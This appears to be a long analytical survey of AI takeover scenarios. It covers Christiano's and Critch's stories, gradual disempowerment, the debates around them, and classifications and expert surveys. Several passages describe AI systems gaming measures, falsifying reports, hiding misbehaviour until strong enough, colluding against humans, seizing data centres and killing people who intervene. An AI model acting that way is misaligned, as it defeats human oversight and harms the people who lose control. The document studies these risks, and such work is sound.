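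By this point, the systems' real goal is to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. While people still understand what the systems are doing, the best way to achieve this is to prevent problems. Later, AI systems build the sensors, maintain the communications and investigate complaints. Watchdog systems still give warnings, and at first some of these lead to real improvements. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find one, and people gradually lose the ability to tell which stories are true. Ordinary AI auditors report that all is well, while more sceptical ones always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way people can understand.

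In the end, AI systems break into the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report.

The warning signs in the 2021 story are quite different from those in Part I. In Part I, people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the failures resemble ordinary lobbying and self-serving bureaucracy. In the 2021 story, everyone recognises the early failures as plain fraud, and people respond competently. Life also improves by every measure people have, and for a long time the improvement is real. But because people succeed in removing the visible failures, they have nothing left to learn from, while the number of warnings keeps growing.

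The point of no return is also easier to place, at least roughly, in the 2021 story than in Part I, where human influence fades without any clear boundary. The 2021 story ends with an abrupt seizure, but people have lost their chance well before that. At one stage they still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down, although a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Later they can no longer tell which warnings are real, and would not know what to shut down or why. The data centres fall later still, and experts in the story are not especially surprised.

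Every AI system in the story is itself misaligned. The factory's AI knows that its owner would not want a false report, and the adviser knows the same about the Ponzi scheme. Critch's production web puts more of the blame on competition between firms. The title of Christiano's story includes "outer" because the systems pursue exactly what their training rewarded, so the story needs no hidden ambitions of the kind in Part II. Christiano considers the absence of such ambitions one of the less realistic parts of the story. He expects that systems with other goals would usually turn on people sooner.

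In the story, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He thought it at least as likely that AI systems would commit fraud and theft everywhere much earlier, and that the institutions meant to correct this would collapse.

### How much depends on speed

The stories assume what Christiano calls a slow takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes more than two decades to double. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, with no such four-year doubling beforehand, at about one in three. The 2021 story runs faster than his standard might suggest, with roughly three years between a world that is starting to look strange and an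 explosion in AI capability. He guessed that the real interval would be between 3 and 30 years. He thought a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, while a much slower one would give people time to solve the problems.

The speed of takeoff also affects where the failure happens. Christiano expects less deployment in a faster takeoff, which brings him closer to the single-system scenario he initially doubted. In *What failure looks like*, he wrote that the basic problems would be much the same but would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. A laboratory's newest model could game the measures used to evaluate it or hide its aims, just as many automated companies could.

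On this view, slower AI progress makes many agents more likely by allowing more time for deployment, but it doesn't guarantee them. A government could keep a slowly improving system secret, so that few others ever used one. A single developer could also sell the same model to every bank, ministry and army. Deployment would then be as broad as Christiano imagines, but the systems might share the same hidden goals, which would make it less clear that they were many agents.

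### Do AI systems that defect together count as one?

If we count AI systems as separate only when they might seriously come into conflict, their number can change during the story. Before the crisis in Part II there are many. They work for rival companies and governments, and some would expose another's fraud if they benefited from doing so. Christiano thinks the systems in the 2021 story also compete all the time, mostly in ordinary ways such as selling hamburgers. During the Part II crisis, the systems stop obeying people at about the same time because they react to the same event, but this does not make them one agent, any more than the depositors in a bank run are one agent. China's warlords also took power at around the same time, but they spent years fighting one another, often for control of the government in Beijing.

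AI systems should count as one agent if they have agreed to act together and would keep the agreement after people had lost control, even if they have different makers and different goals. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions two standard reasons to think they could rely on such an agreement. They might inspect one another's code, or each might reason that others in its position would reach the same decision. Developers may also encourage cooperation without meaning to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in 2026 that training AI systems to work together is useful but can generalise dangerously into coordination that nobody authorised.

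The distinction between a loose group of AI systems and one that acts as a single agent matters most before the crisis. People could offer one member of a loose group a reward for informing on the others, and this might work if the AI believed that people would keep their promise. It would not work with a group that acted as one, because no member would have separate interests to appeal to.

Shulman described a possible outcome in which the defectors never unite. AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control because the Japanese solve alignment in time. All three states then coexist, leaving at least two AI powers that might fight each other.

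## Scenarios in which competing firms stop needing people

Critch puts more weight than Christiano on the pressure that firms and countries exert on one another. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) contains several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause.

### The production web

In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and rival technology companies use it to build management assistants. The software analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows, messages and working relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also manage their staff directly and even settle disputes. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and some replace their chief executives with it.

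No law requires anyone to use the software, but companies that leave decisions to people start to fall behind. The most automated companies also negotiate faster and more creatively, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a small economy that can operate with no input from other companies. Critch calls this network the *production web*. Within a few years, robots and software replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

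Human oversight fails in fairly mundane ways. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies' deals, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

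Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies no longer gain anything by pleasing people, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive. The point of no return comes before any of these shortages, probably while living standards are still rising.

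### Why stopping one firm might not help

Critch retells the story with different companies and institutions taking the same steps:

| Version | What starts it | How human oversight falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software that advises managers and then replaces them | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies, which leaves auditors little to examine |
| Engineering first | Software that writes code and then replaces engineers | The same |
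| Banks adapt | Management software again | Banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the rest relax their rules or fall behind |

In the last version, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web. The governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they don't shut it down.

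The result is the same each time because competition to produce is a robust agent-agnostic process. Critch's example of such a process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who leads and picks the route. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them. To predict what a market will do, he would ask whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any one firm intends.

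Competition keeps firms automating, because a firm that automates late loses business until it catches up or closes. Critch can therefore predict that people will lose their roles without knowing whether managers or engineers will lose theirs first.

Suppose a regulator shuts down the largest automated construction company. Its customers still want buildings, so a rival with similar software takes the orders. If the company's engineers instead manage to design its AI to protect the water supply, and it turns down contracts that would drain a river, the rival takes those contracts. Critch concludes that changing the structure of the whole market might be easier than changing one participant at a time.

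He sees some value in work on individual AI systems, since the production web would not form if every agent had a strong enough preference against pushing people aside. But he thinks societies will also need to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, and he admits that nobody has worked out what level is tolerable. Not all such processes are harmful, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at providing regulation, which might help regulation keep up with AI.

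The pressure may be weaker than these stories suggest. One reader, who considered the post among the most important on the subject, pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation. Another thought the biggest problems come from the aims of particular AI systems, and that the post distracted from them.

### The flash economy and the flash war

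Critch also describes a faster version of the production web, called a flash economy, which takes about two years. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a currency called GasCoin and releases free bargaining software to get people to use it. Developers turn the software into *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), programs that look for profitable deals, arrange them by email and keep a share of the profits. Five are running after a month and dozens after two. Better bargaining earns them more GasCoin, so they buy computing power and begin their own AI research. Some set up anonymous news sites and publish true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company.

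In the second half of the year, one wealthy DAO buys up property companies and starts building free solar-powered homes. By the end of month 12, it completes 100,000 a day. House prices fall, so the DAO gives existing homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from lobbying against it. Some officials are worried, but the DAOs seem to be doing good, and governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to disarm, partly by sending lethal drones to some of their leaders.

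Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, in ten days. The three DAOs avoid a war by dividing the planet and the space above it into sectors, which they fortify against one another. People die out for the same reasons as before.

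The flash economy belongs in the fast, multipolar cell of Critch's table because its three DAOs might still fight each other, and so count as separate agents. It is less clearly a case of gradual loss of control, because once the DAOs send armed drones to heads of state, they are taking power by force, much as a single system would.

Critch does not say how fast such a story could really happen, but he finds it particularly plausible that, at any speed, several agents would be involved. He argues that competition favours whoever produces fastest, so factories that build factories are more likely to appear where many agents are trading and competing than where one is in charge. This is a good reason to expect rapid production in a world that already has many agents, but a weaker reason to expect many agents in a world with rapid production, because the same competition could let one producer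 outgrow the others. In the story, one of the three DAOs begins to expand faster, and its rivals survive because it agrees to divide the territory.

The flash war happens even faster. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically with all available weapons, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, human operators have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, and a false report has the same result. Adding human operators does not help, because each country still relies on threatening the other with annihilation. Better detectors would reduce the risk, so Critch accepts that the war is also an accident. He adds that a slower war would leave more time for someone to make peace. The flash war can happen without any AI seeking power, and no AI rules afterwards,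 so it involves a loss of control but not much of a takeover.

### Would aligned firms avoid this?

Christiano objected in the comments that competition does not explain why the production web harms people. A firm whose AI does what the shareholders want, he argued, could automate fully, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as any other firm. He asked where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI should put as much effort into securing them as other systems put into securing electricity. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming could also explain the situation to the board. He concluded that the firms in the story are badly misaligned, and that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that they are.

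Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and he thought it unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one. 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. This arithmetic applies if small faults compound and nobody corrects them. His second reply was about why nobody would correct them. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to carry on without meeting them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may even prevent one.

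For Christiano, standard examples of misalignment include an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, and one that behaves well only when someone can check. One commenter suggested that the two men might disagree mainly about how much effort checking would take. A system that drifted without checks would be only slightly misaligned if a small team could do the checking in a few days, but more seriously misaligned if it took much of the effort that went into training the system.

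They also disagreed about how much looking after people would disadvantage a firm against its competitors. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. He imagined an economy in which the average investor saves 99% of their income and one investor saves only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the less thrifty investor's share would have fallen by about half. If each investor's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the 95% saver's wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and their share would fall by only 31%. An investor could therefore spend much more than others on human welfare and still own a great deal at the end.

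Critch described a different kind of competition, between two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one country, a subculture begins to favour efficiency over everything else, in steps too small to alarm anyone. This makes the country more productive, and the other copies it to keep up. The efficient parts of both economies then work together so well that they overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asked for a concrete example, because he could not see why competition would favour firms that cooperated in this way. He said an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he would try to clear up the confusion in another post.

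Shulman sided with Christiano for a political reason. He thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion output in 2021, and China produced more than $14 trillion. If these governments' AI advisers were honest, they would warn that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders. Another commenter doubted that leaders would judge their advisers' competence correctly. Leaders might wrongly trust an AI to manage a military stand-off because it had done well at many other tasks, and it would then persuade them in good faith to make hair-trigger threats.

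Christiano seems to be right that the production web requires misaligned firms. Markets already fall somewhat short of his ideal, since a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. But governments can forbid that, and honest AI would make it easier to detect. Competition still helps explain why people would use systems they could not trust and then stop checking them. Shulman himself called competitive pressure the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

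### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

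People can buy coffee because others pay for their work. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, money stops going mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. There may be little warning, because in one simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change.

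Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them or lose followers to less harmful ones. AI systems that can write, recommend and repeat ideas might sustain such an ideology without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, early example of a cultural pattern spreading through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data. People later found that other companies' models could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

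States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats too many people may lose its revenue or have its troops refuse an order. AI could supply the revenue and replace the troops, while better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil income, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway, which was a well-established democracy before it found oil, has remained one, so the institutions a state has when the new income arrives probably matter a great deal.

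Kulveit and colleagues doubt that if the economy, culture or the state failed people, the other two would correct it, because money can buy political influence and favourable publicity as easily as it can fund good causes. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits to shape both laws and attitudes for decades. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages and the state supports them with taxes on AI, they become more dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

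None of this requires an AI that seeks power. People might face *relative disempowerment*, in which they live comfortably but have little influence. Under *absolute disempowerment*, they might be unable to afford food or land because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. The main difference from Critch's production web is that disempowerment can start in any of the three systems. In both accounts and in Christiano's, a country that resists alone is likely to fall behind.

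The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which lesser harms weaken political and economic institutions over time until some shock brings about an irreversible collapse. The final loss in an accumulative catastrophe may therefore be sudden, as in Christiano's cascade of automation failures. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a final shock.

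### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people might lose power in this way, but doubts that everyone would. He guesses that a scenario in which developers solve technical alignment but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

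Davidson argues that even if people no longer earned wages, some would still own the companies, land and computers. Their AI systems could invest for them as skilfully as any competitor. AI systems might earn wages, but developers can copy them cheaply, so competition should push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them. Governments could tax anything they earned above that. As long as people had most of the money, they would decide which films, news and companions were worth producing.

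Davidson expects only a few dozen people to control the leading states and AI companies. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the laboratories would all lose power while honest, superintelligent advisers were warning them that it was about to happen. The group would be small enough to make a deal, and because its members would meet repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking it.

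Kulveit answered that owning things is less secure than it looks. Property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages would rely more on that state. One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner whose pension is stolen may starve. The same co-author noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Another commenter pointed out that this is a better argument that power will become concentrated than that AI will take control, because the rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people.

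Kulveit argued that culture shapes what people want, so money does not determine it. He said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. He added that ideas that badly harmed Musk would also reduce his influence, so fewer people would copy him.

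Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about what it means for a government's AI to be aligned. If the AI serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. If it serves the government as an institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving decisions they do not really make. Davidson asked why officials would not notice this and change the AI's goals. The answer may depend on whether any official still has the authority and knowledge to do so.

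A co-author suggested that leaders might see the danger and accept it anyway. For example, a ruler might choose a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI would take over. Others would then need to make similar deals to keep up. Leaders in this scenario don't have to be ignorant of the danger, but they do have to care little about what happens later. Davidson also expects people with long and comfortable lives ahead of them to take fewer risks.

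Davidson wrote a stronger version of the theory himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds more adapting their models. The AI systems do not seek power but are still misaligned, and to compete, people must use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own ends. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies stop selling AI that tells people the truth about it. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought that such large cultural changes were unlikely, and that AI systems which were not sabotaging anyone could probably do enough alignment research to solve the problem.

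Critch, by contrast, gave at least a 10% chance in the 2021 comments to a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humans die out, and at most about 3% to a takeover by one dominant power. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct, with the last people probably dying in the 2040s. These figures and Davidson's factor of ten are personal judgements, and they do not measure quite the same thing, because Davidson's factor applies only where AI is aligned, while Critch's figures also include misaligned AI.

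### Could people wait and respond later?

Davidson also thinks it makes sense to leave most of this work until later, because gradual disempowerment would be visible as it happened, and by then people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. Arbel and colleagues defend their plan for companies run by AI on related grounds. They argue that humans would keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment would be political.

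This works only as long as votes still change what governments do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from routine delegation, in which people keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. People are permanently disempowered only when they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this standard, a city that lets AI run its buses has lost nothing important if the council can cancel the contract and hire drivers, but it has lost more if there are no drivers left to hire and the council's only advice comes from the same AI.

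*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A government that still needs its workers has a reason to protect them, and might write payments to them into law in a form that is hard to undo. Thirty years later the same government could afford much larger payments but might have less reason to make them. Davidson suggests a scheme of this kind, in which the state would use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money once and require them to invest it and live on the returns. People would then not depend on a new decision each year, though they would still depend on the state to protect their property.

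### The comparison with kings

Kulveit offered the British monarchy as evidence that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say in the taxes or the spending. In the same way, AI systems might one day collect and spend money in the name of people who have no control over it.

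Another commenter replied that kings lost their power through force or the threat of it, not through a quiet drift. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, and his opponents beheaded him. His son James II tried again and lost his throne to a king who accepted tighter limits. Britain lost its American colonies after imposing unpopular taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. In the AI equivalent, AI systems would take some countries by force, and the rest would then surrender. The commenter thought this was much closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

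The same commenter described a more peaceful part of the story that fits Kulveit's argument better. Most of the best writers were commoners. Kings and nobles read their work, and some were sincerely persuaded to share power. AI systems that produced most of the world's entertainment and argument might persuade people in a similar way. But the French court put up with Voltaire's opinions partly because it had no equally witty writer on its side. With AI, by contrast, good writing could become so cheap that even groups with 1% of the resources might produce pro-human material as engaging as everything else.

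The monarchy does show that an office can survive for centuries after its power has gone, but also that the people who took over that power often had to fight for it. A third commenter added that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed, since they needed the support of wealthy nobles, who could remove them. Rulers who need others to fight, govern and pay taxes have to listen to them. That supports Kulveit's view of why states serve their citizens now, even if the handover to AI would be less peaceful than he suggests.

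### Resistance

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh describe positive feedback, in which each loss of human influence leads to the next, but no negative feedback to slow the process. People in these accounts mostly watch. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already resisted AI through writers' strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did.

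Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and more protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. People might also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, a point at which the expectation of superhuman AI causes such upheaval that it changes how the technology develops, or stops it. Opponents of AI might then face a bloc of companies and workers whose income depends on it.

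The same objection applies to the simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). In the simulation, corrective measures delay irreversible disempowerment from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but do not prevent it. This result depends heavily on the choice to build the model around three mechanisms that reinforce one another.

This criticism applies less to Critch's production web, because in one version people do demand a shutdown and fail to get it. Kulveit and colleagues answer part of the criticism in advance by arguing that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. They also expect competition between countries to reduce national differences, although this would take time and might not work against a bloc as large as the European Union.

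It is unclear from history how much resistance would achieve. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that governments that defeat a revolt may come out of it stronger. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before people suddenly rebelled. By then, rebellion might be too late. The British government needed human soldiers to put down the machine-breakers, and those soldiers could in principle have refused. If people resist while the police and army are still human, the police and soldiers could likewise refuse to suppress them, and the people resisting can also stop work that the economy still needs.

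## How classifications and expert surveys sort the scenarios

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven AI takeover scenarios, most of them by Bostrom, Christiano and Critch. They sorted the scenarios by speed of takeoff, number of AI systems and type of misalignment. They defined a fast takeoff as a sudden jump in AI capability, well beyond what past progress would suggest, which is close to what Carlsmith calls a discontinuous takeoff. A scenario in which AI improves very quickly but without such a jump therefore counts as slow.

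| Scenario | Takeoff | AI systems in control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence ("brain in a box") | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Slow | Many | Inner |
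| Slow takeoff with one winner | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

In the last scenario, Kokotajlo's, AI systems spread through the economy much as in Christiano's stories, but then one of them buys more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else.

Three of the scenarios have identical entries. Clarke and Martin distinguish them by how far the AI systems' goals are from what people want. In Part I, the systems pursue measures that cover much of what people care about, so it would be hard for them to kill everyone without doing worse on those measures. Clarke and Martin guess there is an even chance that these systems would leave some people alone. The measures in the factory story are easier to game, and the firms in the production web care only about output and don't need to fool anyone. The point of no return comes sooner when the systems'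 goals are further from ours. Other things being equal, it comes earliest in Part II, because those systems only have to stop people from taking back control. People could therefore lose control at very different times, even among slow scenarios with many agents.

### Does speed go with number in this set?

Five of the seven scenarios fit the expected pattern, in which fast takeoffs involve one system and slow ones involve many. The exceptions are the flash economy and Kokotajlo's story. But most of the scenarios are slow and most involve many systems, so we would expect a good number to fit even if speed were unrelated to the number of systems.

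The phi coefficient allows for this. It measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect match, with negative values if they tend to exclude each other. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of fast scenarios with one system and with several, and *c* and *d* the same for slow scenarios. Then

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

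Here *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1 and *d* is 4, so φ = 3/10, or 0.3. This is a weak association, and seven stories are very few. If we assigned the two "fast" labels and the two "one system" labels at random, at least one story would get both in 11 cases out of 21, so a match this good would come up by chance slightly more than half the time.

The result also depends on how the scenarios are counted. φ rises to 0.47 if the outer and inner versions of the single superintelligence are counted as separate scenarios, and falls to 0.17 if Christiano's three stories are treated as variations on one scenario. Clarke and Martin later created four more scenarios by changing the assumptions of the first seven. All four are slow and three involve many systems. Adding them gives a φ of 0.24.

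The main problem is that people chose which stories to write, and adding more stories would not solve it. Christiano was offering an alternative to the usual story of a sudden takeover, and Critch wrote the flash economy as a faster version of his own production web. Neither was drawing at random from possible futures, and the table leaves out futures that nobody has thought of or that make dull stories, however likely they are. The coefficient describes what people have written about AI takeover, so we can't read a probability from it.

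### Competitive pressure and warning signs

In a follow-up article, Clarke and Martin asked what else would have to be true for each scenario to happen. In the fast scenario with one system, the AI must be able to take power from a very weak starting position, but people's behaviour needs little explanation because they have no time to respond. In most of the slow scenarios, people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often after things have started to go wrong. The usual explanation for this is competitive pressure, backed by lobbying from those who benefit from AI.

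The more visible the trouble in a story, the more pressure it takes for people to carry on. Part I has few obvious disasters, so fairly ordinary incentives might be enough. The production web needs very strong ones, because people carry on even though they can see that they are losing control. In their first article, Clarke and Martin thought the factory story needed somewhat more pressure than Part I, or faster progress, since otherwise the accidents would make people stop. In their second, they thought it assumed less pressure, since people in the story work so hard at fixing faults. Both readings are reasonable, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single entry in a classification like this.

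Researchers disagree about whether the pressure to prevent the danger would be strong enough. Ngo expects that an unprecedented danger would create unprecedented support for preventing it. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, because no country has used them in war since 1945. Clarke and Martin reply that the comparison only works if a smaller version of the disaster has already happened, the harm follows quickly from the decision, and everyone is sure of it beforehand. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. Part I looks much more like climate change than like nuclear war, because the harm comes late and people can dispute it at every stage.

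Warning signs don't always help either. Clarke and Martin think the danger is greatest when people can correct some faults in their AI systems but not all, as in the factory story, where corrections work long enough for people to hand more over to the systems and then fail. There would be no catastrophe if people could correct every fault as it appeared, and if they could correct none, failures would pile up early and might frighten everyone into stopping.

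There might also be no warning. A factory's AI and its auditor's AI might both realise that someone would eventually discover any fraud, and behave well until they were strong enough that discovery wouldn't matter. Small disasters could also leave people less able to respond to a big one. For example, an AI adviser that misled a government might destroy the trust that countries need to agree on limits on AI.

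Someone who becomes convinced that AI progress will be slow should move some of their probability from a takeover by one system to a takeover by many, and some to people noticing the problem and dealing with it. How much goes to the latter depends on what they think about competitive pressure.

### Number as a dimension of risk

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions. One is the number of agents, which the paper calls polarity. Others include whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it follows directly from its cause or arises through feedback and cascades. Chin applies the dimensions to six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control.

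Chin defines sudden loss of control as one AI rapidly becoming superintelligent, and gradual loss as something no single agent causes. These definitions make every sudden loss single-agent and every gradual loss multi-agent, so the scheme has no place for a sudden loss to several AI systems or a gradual loss to one.

Chin's historical examples fit the two scenarios less neatly. The example of sudden loss is the coup of September 1973, in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. The coup was quick and hard to reverse, but many officers had to plan and carry it out together. The example of gradual loss is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. Many trading programs were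 involved and trading had become automated over years, but one large sell order started the crash and it was over in minutes.

Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that the classification includes the six risks because people commonly discuss them. The classification is still useful in practice because the two kinds of loss need safeguards at different stages. Most measures against sudden loss come before release, such as halting development when models get close to dangerous levels of automated research. Gradual loss is harder to prevent that early because it comes from capable AI that people want. Most of the work has to happen later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still afford what they need.

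Other writers separate sudden from gradual loss without specifying how many AI systems are involved. Kulveit and colleagues trace sudden loss either to a jump in capability or to "a coordinated betrayal", which could involve many systems. Jedlička calls gradual scenarios a new class of AI risk, but includes accounts of both steady progress towards a technological singularity and disempowerment. In all these accounts, changes build up over time, which could happen with one dominant AI or with thousands.

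### A survey from 2020

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked experts to compare takeovers by one AI with takeovers by many. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They published a summary in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to have been the cause.

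| Option | What respondents read, in brief | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of world domination, and little of what we value survives | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Several AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, and people die out or permanently lose all influence | 16% |
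| War or misuse (two options) | AI makes a human war catastrophic, or people deliberately misuse AI | 26% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The 26% figure for war and misuse looks too low. According to the published summary, each of the five named scenarios had a mean of at least 15%, which would put war and misuse together at 30% or more. The means don't have to add up to 100%, because respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The 26% comes from Clarke and Martin, who seem to have subtracted their 49% for the three takeover scenarios combined and their 25% for other causes from 100%.

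On these figures, respondents thought a takeover by many systems about twice as likely as a takeover by one. However, the wording favours that result. To choose "Superintelligence", a respondent had to accept all three of one system, hostile goals and a quick rise. Part I required only that people lose "some influence", a much weaker condition than world domination. Some of the answers under "other" were also variations on the takeover scenarios, so the true split could be different.

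The survey provides even less evidence about whether speed is related to the number of systems. Its only single-system option described a fast scenario, and its options with many systems did not mention speed. A respondent who expected Kokotajlo's slow takeoff with one winner would have had to choose "other" or an option that did not quite fit.

Respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The middle half of the answers for the single superintelligence ranged from 5% to 20%. Confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper, adds that people tended to worry slightly more about problems in their own field. Those in policy gave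 more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to AI systems with the wrong goals.
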